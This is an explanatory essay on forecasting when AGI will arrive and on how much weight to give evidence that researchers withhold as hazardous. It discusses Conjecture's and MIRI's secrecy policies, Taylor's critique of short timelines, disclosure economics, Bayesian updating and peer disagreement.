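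Attention hazards explain why someone might withhold a reason that rests entirely on published papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 1,000 published ideas would remove the last obstacle to AGI, and that a company can test 40 a year. If it tested them in random order, it would take about twelve and a half years on average to reach the right one. If a trusted expert correctly narrowed the list to ten, the average would fall to less than two months. Real companies don't search at random, so the expert would save them less time, but would still help them without revealing anything new.

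Announcing a secret also draws attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer that the hidden idea must be valuable. A researcher who claims strong private reasons to expect AGI by 2027 reveals that they think a route exists. Adding that the reasons concern memory narrows the search. The more readers trust the researcher, the more useful the hint is to someone building AGI. It is therefore hard to make withheld evidence persuasive without revealing some of it.

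Bostrom thinks that in many cases people should carry on as if information hazards did not exist, because information does so much good and ignorance has its own dangers. A forecaster whose reasons are hazardous to share still has to weigh the harm of publishing them against the harm of letting everyone else plan around the wrong date.

### Conjecture's rules and the obstacles nobody named

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) was an attempt to turn these worries into rules for staff. Conjecture, an AI safety company, treated anything that would speed up AGI as hazardous. One example was leaking code, a technique or a theory that would make neural networks faster to train. Another was revealing to outsiders that Conjecture was using, or was merely interested in, a published technique for faster training, which would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

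Staff at Conjecture marked each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private one with certain groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public one with anybody. Any new project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Conjecture wanted the lists to be short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At 99% each, the chance is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%.

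In 2023, some of Conjecture's staff posted an essay on LessWrong giving a significant probability to AGI within five years. They knew of no obstacle that they expected to last more than six months under serious effort. They invited readers who disagreed to say so in the comments, but asked them not to name the obstacles.

In this case, the hidden evidence would have supported longer timelines. It can be hazardous for the same reason as evidence for short ones, because companies can use a named obstacle to decide where to direct their effort. Several commenters complied with the request to withhold such evidence. One saw several large obstacles but would not list them. Another bet that ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences could together name more than ten well-defined obstacles. A third objected that the request was bad for debate, but still held back their own examples until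 they had thought about the risk.

One commenter defended the request by arguing that people who are wrong about an obstacle have no reason to mention it, while people who are right would bring AGI closer by mentioning it. But people who are wrong do have a reason, because others can explain the mistake, which lets them move to a shorter timeline. Kokotajlo, who at the time expected AGI in about four years, wanted to hear reasons for a longer timeline. He asked people to send him obstacles privately and promised never to use them to advance AI.

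One of the secrets later came out. A commenter who had worked in AI on and off since 1979 mostly agreed with the essay but thought at least one obstacle remained. Someone else then published a long post on the "agency overhang", roughly the idea that language models were much worse at acting on their own than their other abilities would suggest. The commenter said this was the obstacle and there was no longer any point in hiding it. Withholding the idea had delayed it only until someone else wrote it up, but this is a single case, and a more valuable secret might have stayed hidden for longer.

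When people on both sides withhold evidence, readers can't even tell whether AGI is nearer or further away than the published case suggests, because the withheld evidence could include both methods that would speed it up and obstacles that would slow it down.

### MIRI's reasons for nondisclosure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, adopted a broader rule in 2018. Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

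MIRI was working on what Soares calls deconfusion, which means making concepts such as "optimization" clear enough that people can reason about them without talking nonsense. Several of his reasons for secrecy were unrelated to danger. MIRI was in a hurry, he thought its half-finished ideas would be little use to others, and researchers could work faster if they did not have to explain and defend their intuitions to a wide audience.

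He was also worried that deconfusion might help people build more capable AI. Researchers who shared this worry had been avoiding whole lines of thought because they had not yet checked where those lines might lead. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and only had to assess its danger before releasing it more widely. Soares reports that people at closed research retreats found they could think more freely. That is plausible, but the evidence is the impressions of researchers who knew what the retreats were for.

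A group with nothing dangerous to hide could have adopted the policy for most of these reasons, so MIRI's silence in 2018 was weak evidence that it knew something important about when AGI would arrive.

According to Soares, MIRI's research might turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish results like that. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which one MIRI's work would resemble, and he thought it might take a long time to find out.

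Soares adds that this worry matters less if timelines are short. If deep learning is already close to AGI, a new theory of optimisation is unlikely to affect capabilities before AGI arrives. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Their secrecy was partly a precaution in case timelines were long, which is easy to miss when MIRI comes up in discussions of private evidence for short ones.

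His point doesn't extend to every kind of secret. A new theory may need many years to influence practice, but a company could perhaps use a better memory for existing language models within months. If publication brings AGI forward by six months, the loss also matters more on short timelines, because it removes a quarter of the preparation time when AGI is two years away and a fortieth when it is twenty years away. Conjecture noted that secrets are easier to keep for one month than for ten years, so short timelines also make secrecy more practical.

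### What secrecy cost, and a defence of waiting

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from outside. Thomas Kwa describes some of these drawbacks in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), a written dialogue with the LessWrong users Bird Concept and Raemon. Kwa worked for a year from September 2022, later part-time, on a MIRI project that Soares loosely mentored. Soares kept most of his detailed thinking from the team because it was close to ideas that could advance AI. He thought the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of telling them more.

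The team also needed his approval to pass on anything he had told them. Since the project was meant to help them absorb his way of thinking, they struggled to separate his ideas from their own, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. Kwa came to believe that they had been too cautious. When they eventually discussed the project with an outside researcher, the researcher pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The project had produced little, which may have made its secrets look less valuable to Kwa, but the criticism would have been useful either way.

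*I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023) is a broader attack on withholding research for fear of shortening timelines. It argues that any promising work on making AI safe will have some bearing on how to make it capable, so people who avoid everything hazardous will also avoid the research most likely to help. One commenter replied that if an idea is correct and AGI requires it, other people will discover it anyway, so a safety researcher can keep thinking about it privately and discuss it freely once someone else has published it.

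The same premise had made one of Sotala's respondents more willing to share ideas. If rediscovery is likely, silence and publication both do less harm, because the idea will come out soon anyway. Publishing a year early gives an extra year both to companies building AGI and to people preparing for it, so the decision depends on which group would use the time better. Waiting does further harm when the idea is a forecast. If someone has good private reasons to expect AGI in 2027, and those reasons become public only that year, governments and safety researchers will have lost most of the warning.

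### One optimist among several holders

Even if most people who know a hazardous idea keep quiet, one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants the best for the world and anyone can act alone. Each person estimates the value of acting, with some random error. If acting would in fact be harmful, it takes only one person who badly overestimates its value for the harm to happen. The chance of this is

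P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where N is the number of people and p is the chance that any one of them wrongly judges the action to be good. Suppose five people have a dangerous idea about AGI, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. All five stay silent with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the idea gets out 41% of the time. With twenty people it gets out 88% of the time. To keep the risk for five people down to 10%, each would need to make this mistake only about 2% of the time.

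The formula assumes that their errors are independent, but five people who read the same forum and share the same views about risk tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, they all make the same decision, and the risk falls back to 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests. In one four-person version of their model, each person should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in the estimate. Another remedy is a majority vote. With five people who each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority wrongly votes to publish less than 1% of the time. But a vote requires the holders to find one another and discuss the idea, and they may disagree about disclosure itself. If they can't vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should imagine how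 the vote would go and act on the result.

Letting any member of a group block a good action can likewise make the group too cautious. Conjecture required every member of a private project to agree before making anything from it public. If publishing the information would do good, and each of five members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one of them will block it 41% of the time. Conjecture may have accepted this because it thought a leak would be much worse than a delay. But a unanimity rule will keep some harmless evidence from people trying to forecast AGI.

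Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whose contemporaries would have voted against them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was useful. Neither explanation settles whether AI researchers today are too quick or too slow to publish.

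One of their examples shows how hard it is to decide whether to share an idea, even for someone who is right about the science. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, although he correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

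### Judging an idea alone

Rotblat had an experimental result, but someone with a private reason to expect AGI soon usually has an untested idea, and has to judge alone whether it would work and whether it is dangerous. The second judgement depends on the first, because an idea that doesn't work cannot help anyone build AGI. The usual ways to find out whether it works are to publish it, ask experts about it or try to build it, and all of these risk spreading it.

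A person can also be right to keep an idea secret even if they believe it probably won't work. Suppose the idea has a 10% chance of working, and publishing it would do 100 units of harm if it works and none if it doesn't. Publishing would also do 5 units of good either way, by helping people make better forecasts. The expected harm is 10 units, which is more than the good, so silence is the better choice. But an idea with a 90% chance of failing may be only slight evidence that AGI is close. So the fact that someone withholds an idea doesn't show that they have strong evidence, even if they are honest and careful.

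Before publishing logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, MIRI worked hard to check that it was not dangerous. Soares remarked in 2018 that machine-learning researchers did not use it. The check may still have been sensible given what MIRI knew at the time, but it shows that a cautious group can hesitate to publish on very little evidence of danger.

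Conjecture's policy partly addressed the problem of judging alone. One coordinator knew about every secret project, and staff had to consult trusted outsiders before they made private information public. But an idea that stayed secret might never reach those outsiders. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has criticised this kind of secrecy for shielding arguments from scrutiny. An individual who withholds a reason on a forum usually has no review process, and least wants to tell experts at building AI, who are best able to find a mistake in it.

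## The case for giving withheld evidence little weight

Outsiders can't tell an organisation with excellent secret reasons for a short timeline from one with bad reasons or none. *The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 LessWrong essay by Jessica Taylor, describes an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organisation said it was keeping many of its reasons secret because publishing them would make AGI arrive even sooner. When Taylor described this to a colleague, he called it "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought this was the most likely explanation.

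Taylor's essay appeared a year after MIRI made nondisclosure its default. It discusses who benefits from predictions that AGI will arrive soon and mostly doesn't address the technical arguments for them. Taylor saw little merit in those arguments and thought the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had already made the main objections.

Taylor starts with money. Someone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is achievable soon. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project with 1.3 billion euros, by Taylor's figure, but no one had simulated a human brain by 2019.

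Fear of a rival can also bring in money. Taylor's first example is the Cold War "missile gap", when the US Air Force overstated the size of the Soviet arsenal. She calls this a lie told to justify building more weapons, although a commenter pointed out that the page she linked describes an intelligence failure that politicians exploited.

Taylor's better example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and spent about $400 million trying to reach AI through logic programs running on many processors at once. American computer companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the Defense Department began a large programme that included self-steering tanks. In 1992, as the Japanese project was ending well short of its goals, the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately thought colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government support.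 The sources were anonymous and hedged, but they described the motive Taylor suspects. She had heard similar talk that careless people would build AGI soon, so careful people had to build it first and discuss their strategy in private.

Finally, Taylor argues that the way AI researchers respond to critics protects short timelines. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day were inadequate, colleagues at MIT avoided having lunch with him. In 2018 Marcus posted that a leading researcher now seemed to share his doubts about deep learning, and several AI researchers replied that he should propose a solution, or take his criticism to scientific conferences instead of magazines. Taylor's reasoning is that if critics may speak only when they have an alternative, every criticism comes with a new proposal for reaching AGI, and nobody is left to argue that AGI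 may be far away.

This seems to be the weakest part of the essay. Yann LeCun, who told Marcus to stop criticising without offering alternatives, was also telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Zachary Lipton, another of the researchers Taylor quoted, replied that she had left out context and that he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note linking to his reply and clarified that she was criticising the norms these researchers applied, whatever they believed about AGI.

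Taylor's claim was more limited than the word "scam" in her title suggests. She was not certain that AGI would take more than 20 years, and she did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying. She mainly blamed motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them without checking it. She thought it possible but unlikely that some researchers had private information that AGI was close.

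### Bias in both directions

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to Taylor's language, first in the comments and then in an essay called *Against Lie Inflation*. He wanted to keep the word "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false. He argued that if the word also covers unconscious bias, people will get angry and stop listening to criticism they might otherwise have accepted. A later reply on LessWrong pointed out that bias, unlike an innocent mistake, responds to incentives, so blaming people for it may do some good.

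Whether a researcher is lying or sincere but biased matters less to someone deciding how far to move a forecast. Either kind of researcher would claim to have strong secret reasons for expecting AGI soon even if it were decades away, so the claim is weak evidence in both cases.

Alexander's other, stronger objection was that Taylor had listed only the pressures that make forecasts too early. Alexander compared this to showing that many people support a political party because of their families or its advertising, then concluding that the party is a scam without asking whether the same is true of its opponents. Other commenters described pressures in the opposite direction. Some researchers had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field failed to deliver, and feared that more hype would cause another. A long timeline also sounded more scientific. A researcher who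 predicts that AGI is distant but that narrower AI will change the world can still attract funding, without having to think about what AGI would do.

Taylor answered that courts hear one side's case even though somebody could argue the other, and that she could not honestly have written an equally strong essay about bias towards long timelines. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. The results would be better evidence of the overall direction of the bias than either side's examples.

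Even if Taylor is right about the direction, her argument only supports ignoring the secret reasons. If every AI organisation would claim to have such reasons whether or not AGI was near, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim should not change a forecast based on public evidence. The claim would justify a later forecast only if organisations made it more often when AGI was far away, and Taylor gives no evidence that they do. She agreed with Alexander that business leaders' over-optimism does not make the opposite view correct.

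He added that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, which do not sell AI. A commenter replied that nonprofits and universities offer advice, which is worth more when a technology seems both powerful and dangerous. So the funding argument applies to them too, though perhaps less strongly.

Events since 2019 have favoured the people Taylor criticised, at least on the general direction. One commenter returned to the essay six years later and conceded that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right to think others were underrating it. The shorter forecasts of late 2026 also count against Taylor's low opinion of the technical arguments, but a person's forecast can be roughly right even if the evidence they withheld was worthless.

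### What confidence in a long timeline requires

Nate Soares argued about timelines with Taylor when she worked at MIRI, and the two remember the conversation differently. Soares recalls that she was arguing AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and that he replied that confidently claiming a long timeline requires positive knowledge. He then said in exasperation that, for all they knew, the missing insights were already in published papers and someone only had to put them together. Taylor had taken him to mean that the insights really were already published. She amended her account after he objected, but noted that he had also been talking about AI arriving within 20 years.

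Soares's general point does not depend on whose memory is right. Anyone confident that AGI is fifty years away must believe that something necessary is missing and will be hard to find. Not knowing how to build AGI isn't enough to support that belief, because most people probably wouldn't know how even a year or two before it arrived.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* counters that engineers have to achieve intelligence, and that it won't appear merely because nothing prevents it, just as a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nothing stops it from doing so. The essay also reports Daniel Kokotajlo's reply that things which grow are different. Animal breeding mostly works, for example, although breeders have understood little of the biology. The disagreement is partly about whether training a neural network is more like building a bridge or breeding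 an animal. The essay acknowledges that developers can get a system to do a task without understanding much about it, but expresses doubt that this has produced anything as general as a mind.

Soares's argument is a good reason not to be confident that AGI is far away, but it doesn't make anyone else's withheld evidence more credible. It is also weaker against Taylor's essay than against the position he remembers, because she said there that she was not certain AGI was more than 20 years away.

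### Many claimed insights, few correct ones

AI researchers have a long record of believing that the main problem was nearly solved. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, called Dreyfus's 1965 paper "garbage". Simon himself predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was one of the best-informed people in the field and later won a Nobel Prize in economics, but his expertise and access to the latest results didn't keep him from being badly wrong.

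A participant in a LessWrong discussion of secret research argued from this record that, without specific evidence, outsiders should see almost no chance that any one researcher's secrets are enough to produce AGI. The participant reasoned that many people in AI say they have important secrets, and many of them have done fairly impressive work.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the listener comes to hear the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 AI researchers, and that each has a 1% chance of claiming to hold a key insight if AGI is far away and a 1.5% chance if it is near. If a listener picks one researcher in advance, asks, and hears the claim, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favor of AGI being near. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 makes the claim is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, if AGI is far away, and even higher if it is near.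 Learning that somebody in the field makes the claim is therefore almost no evidence that AGI is near. Most people hear about secret insights this way, because people talk about the researchers who claim to have them.

The base-rate argument also has a weakness, because every past claim to have the last missing piece of AGI had to be wrong, or AGI would already exist. The record of failure would therefore look much the same one year before AGI as fifty years before it. It shows that researchers often make such claims when they are wrong, but not how far away AGI is.

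Many secrets are also more modest than a complete route to AGI. A professional evaluator of language models described having one on LessWrong. They had once guessed that AGI was four or five breakthroughs away, and companies then made one of those breakthroughs by developing models that reason through problems step by step. The evaluator now had a specific idea for another, which they thought might cover half the remaining distance. They expected to be wrong about the details but at least close to the right area. People are presumably right about ideas like this more often than about complete solutions, but a smaller insight also justifies a smaller change to the forecast.

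Assuming that confident people must know something can be an expensive mistake. A commenter on Taylor's essay gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified as a way to save money, although the calculations did not support this. According to the commenter, Soviet planners assumed the Americans were being rational, wrongly concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy so they would be ready when they learned what it was.

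Funders can still reasonably pay for secret research. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed giving proven researchers something like academic tenure, so that they could work on dangerous ideas without publishing them. Other people would not have to accept opinions or instructions based on the hidden work. Donors can keep their own AGI timelines unchanged while reasonably betting that a researcher will find something useful.

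### What an unexplained claim is worth

A hypothetical example shows how little a claim of withheld evidence can move a forecast. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. A researcher then says they have strong reasons to expect it in that time but can't share them. The reader thinks there is a 30% chance the researcher would say this if AGI is that close, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the forecast rises to about 27%.

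Now suppose the researcher shows the reader the evidence, and the reader checks it and finds it six times as likely if AGI is near. The odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. (The 6 replaces the 1.5, because the researcher only made the claim on account of this evidence. Multiplying the two would count it twice.)

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
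| Nothing | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| An unexplained claim | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| Evidence the reader has checked | 6 | 6 to 4 | 60% |

The 27% can also be read as a bet on whether the hidden reason is any good. If it is as good as the checked evidence, the forecast should be 60%, and if it is worthless, the forecast should stay at 20%. An 18% chance that it is good gives

0.18 × 60% + 0.82 × 20% ≈ 27%

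So the reader who moves to 27% still thinks the secret is probably worthless, and expects that checking it would most likely bring the forecast back down to 20%. A reader who gave more weight to the history of failed claims might put the chance that the secret is good at 1 in 100, which would raise the forecast only to 20.4%.

The researcher in this example can reasonably put the probability at 60% while the reader puts it at 27%. The reader isn't accusing anyone of dishonesty by staying at 27%, and the researcher has no grounds for expecting the reader to go higher.

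An unexplained claim could in principle be as strong as checked evidence. If a researcher has a 30% chance of making the claim when AGI is near and a 5% chance when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 6, even if the researcher discloses nothing else. But it is hard to know whether the 5% is right. People can learn how often a weather forecaster raises false alarms because there is new weather every day. AGI will arrive at most once, so a researcher can only build a record on smaller questions, such as what the next generation of models will be able to do.

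### When silence suggests weak evidence

A result from economics seems to justify an even harsher view. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie about it. Grossman and Milgrom showed that under these conditions buyers end up treating a silent seller as having the worst goods on the market, a result called "unraveling".

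Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50. Sellers above 50 would gain by proving their quality, so they do. The sellers who remain silent average 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to do the same. This continues until only the very worst sellers have nothing to gain from speaking.

For timelines, the argument is that people with strong evidence for a short timeline would show it if they could, because they want to be believed, so those who stay silent must have weak evidence. This fits Taylor's suspicions well, since an organisation that wants funding has a strong reason to show its best evidence.

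But the result depends on disclosure being free. If proof costs each seller 10 points, the unravelling stops at a quality of 20. The silent sellers then average 10, so a seller at 20 would gain 10 points by disclosing, exactly what the proof costs. At a cost above 50, nobody discloses, and silence carries no information about quality.

Hazardous evidence is unusual because the people with the strongest evidence have the most reason to withhold it. Suppose the strength of people's evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Disclosure is harmless below 80, but evidence above 80 would help someone build AGI, and its holder weighs that harm at 60 points. People between about 43 and 80 disclose. Those below 43 stay silent because they have little to show, and those above 80 stay silent because disclosure would do too much harm. The silent group averages 43, and about a third of its members have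 evidence above 80. A listener who took silence as proof of weak evidence would be wrong about that third, whose evidence matters most.

The third comes from assuming that very strong evidence is as common as very weak evidence. The history of AI suggests that very strong evidence is much rarer, and if so, most of the people who stay silent have only weak evidence. The listener also has to believe that the holders care about the harm that disclosure could do. An organisation that cared only about funding would disclose its best evidence anyway or, if it had none, hide the lack by claiming that disclosure would be dangerous.

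People also withhold evidence for more ordinary reasons. One commenter on Taylor's essay agreed that incentives make forecasts too early, but then did what she had criticised by putting significant probability on a short timeline and declining to explain why. The commenter's reasons were complicated, and they did not think they could convey them. The effort of writing out a complicated view can keep good evidence private even when the evidence is harmless.

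Grossman and Milgrom's argument still applies to anything forecasters can reveal at little risk. Another commenter suggested that they could publish their probabilities and say how much of the forecast depends on reasons they won't share. For instance, someone could report a 30% chance of AGI on public evidence alone and 50% with their private reasons included. This reveals little about how to build anything, though even admitting to a secret may draw some attention to it. If a forecaster refuses to share even this much, readers can fairly suspect that the private reasons add little.

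### Errors that survive because nobody can see them

Another LessWrong user replied irritably to the person who evaluates language models. The user complained that if that person explained the idea, others could "shoot it down", and that several leading companies were already working on it anyway. Hiding it from a forum would therefore do little to delay AGI, and would frighten the forum's readers without informing them.

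The evaluator answered that it matters whether a few companies can build AGI or anyone can with a freely available model. They were unsure whether developing the missing abilities would require enormous spending or only a few thousand dollars of computing. If developing them were cheap, publishing a detailed plan would be reckless. They also saw some value in delay even if someone else was bound to find the idea, much as a patient would rather live twelve months than six.

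That is a reasonable defence of keeping the idea private, but it doesn't address the complaint that hidden mistakes go uncorrected. As an invented example, suppose 100 researchers each have an idea that they think would bring AGI close, and 10 of the ideas are right. If they all publish, and critics refute 80% of the wrong ideas without rejecting any right ones, 18 wrong ideas and 10 right ones remain. An idea that has survived criticism then has a 36% chance of being right, compared with 10% for a hidden one. The holders of hidden ideas may still be as confident as if their ideas had survived criticism.

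Publishing a forecast lets outsiders find its errors. After titotal publicly criticized the model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland corrected it. If the AI Futures Project had kept the model secret, it might still be using the uncorrected version, and readers would have no way to know.

Some critics of short timelines would go further and count only evidence that has withstood wide scrutiny and replication. That standard is sensible for a scientific result but too strict for forecasting, because it gives a claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 the same weight as no claim. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same difficulty for governments, which may have to act before good evidence exists or risk acting too late.

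Secrecy can also discourage criticism of arguments that are already public. Taylor recalls that a well-regarded person in AI safety advised her not to write about the technical arguments for short timelines, because getting people to think them through might bring AGI closer. A commenter on her essay suspected that sceptics feel free to publish while people who find the arguments persuasive keep quiet. The commenter compared this to a public debate about whether biological weapons are hard to use, in which someone who knows they are easy to use won't post instructions to prove it.

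Some of these mistakes become visible over time if the holder commits to a date. One reader asked the evaluator when they would admit that the idea had failed. The evaluator had recorded specific predictions privately, which might keep them honest with themselves but gave nobody else anything to check. They also said that 2028 would be a terrible year for revising their view, because their models of AI catastrophe and of AI fizzling out predicted many of the same things for the next few years. Ordinary AI news during that time would barely favor one model over the other (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so even an honest holder would have little chance to discover the mistake.

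## The case for a wide range when informed people disagree

Even readers who give little weight to any one researcher's hidden reasons can see that well-informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, Toby Ord (2026) argues that most people should respond by spreading their probability over a wide range of dates rather than adopting a short or long timeline.

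Someone with a narrow range of dates for AGI has to think that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the question more clearly than they do, but Ord points out that this happens half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb. Many of the forecasters have wide ranges themselves, including some with a reputation for short timelines.

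Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood in March, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

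The table shows several forecasts from *Broad Timelines*, including Ord's own. It also shows Scott Alexander's forecast, from *My AI Opinions* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, early 2025 | AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
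| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Toby Ord | AI that doubles the pace of science and technology, and could take over the world if misaligned | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

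Alexander already does some of what Ord recommends. He puts some probability on dates after 2045 because he might be fundamentally wrong, and because some smart people expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

Ord thinks some of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. A person worried about catastrophe emphasizes that AI could transform the world within a few years, because even a modest chance of that matters a great deal. A more cautious person says it is more likely to take ten to twenty years than a few, and both statements are true on Ord's own distribution.

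A respondent in *What Are the Strongest Arguments for Very Short Timelines?* also argued for a wide range, but as a reason to take short timelines seriously. The respondent wrote that people have good estimates of where AI is and how fast it is moving, but don't know how far it has to go to reach AGI. Since AGI could be close, the respondent argued, its arrival within two to five years deserves a significant probability.

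### How far to move towards a peer

Ord's first reason resembles what philosophers call the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen both defended in 2007. The view concerns disagreement with a peer, someone you would have expected to be as reliable as you on the question before you heard their answer. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends at a group dinner work out each person's share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. On the equal weight view, each should now think the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own.

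On this view, if one person gives AGI within five years an 80% chance and a peer gives it 20%, both should move to about 50%. Thomas Kelly objected that this ignores how well each of them reasoned. If the evidence they share supports 80%, the first person has read it correctly and the second has made a mistake, yet both have to move. Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts alongside the two opinions, so the person who read it correctly may stay closer to 80%. He accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

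The respondent who based their argument on the unknown destination similarly wrote that it would be a big mistake to rule out very short timelines by averaging the predictions of people who have no detailed model of how AGI might arrive quickly.

Kelly's reply helps readers more with public arguments than with withheld ones. Anyone can check Lifland's list of gaps for missing items and weight his forecast accordingly. When a forecaster withholds the evidence, readers have only their opinion and record to go on, though the forecaster can still use Kelly's argument to stay near their own forecast.

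*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to relying on numbers given without evidence. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, others would ask for their evidence rather than average that figure with their own. The essay is about the risk of human extinction, and it supports putting numbers on forecasts in general, but its point about government also applies to timelines. Officials who restrict people's freedom because of a forecast have to be able to explain it to the public, and an average of several people's guesses doesn't give them an explanation.

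### When a forecast can stand in for its reasons

In principle, a forecast can convey the strength of its evidence even if the forecaster never reveals it. Robert Aumann proved the relevant theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people have a common prior, which means they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. If they then learn different things, and their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

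Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 20% chance of AGI within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. Ana finds hazardous evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, which takes her to 60%. Ben separately finds evidence against, with a ratio of one half, which takes him to 11%. They tell each other only these percentages. Ben knows where Ana started, so he can divide her new odds by her old ones:

1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6

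He now knows how strong her evidence is without knowing what it is. He multiplies his own odds of 1 to 8 by 6 and gets 6 to 8, or 43%. Ana uses his 11% in the same way and also arrives at 43%. More complicated cases can take several rounds, but John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two such people always agree eventually if each could have learned only a finite number of different things.

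If forecasters met these conditions, people with hazardous evidence could publish a probability and withhold the evidence. In practice, readers don't know what probability a forecaster started from. If Ana had started at 50%, her 60% would reflect a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and Ben should move to 16% instead of 43%. Ben can't tell from her announcement where she started. Someone who thinks training a neural network is like breeding animals will start with a higher probability of AGI soon than someone who thinks it is like building a bridge, and neither may be able to quantify the difference.

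A common prior also requires people to agree on what each piece of evidence would mean. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Even two people who have read the same documents can therefore reach different conclusions without either making an obvious mistake.

The theorem also assumes that both people update correctly and report honestly, and Taylor doubts that AI researchers do. Many published forecasts cover different milestones, and some have already been adjusted towards other forecasters' views. If Ana had moved towards Ben before announcing her number, it would partly reflect his own opinion.

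When two people still disagree after comparing forecasts, at least one of the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem has failed. The theorem doesn't show which one, or who should change their forecast.

### Pooling three forecasts

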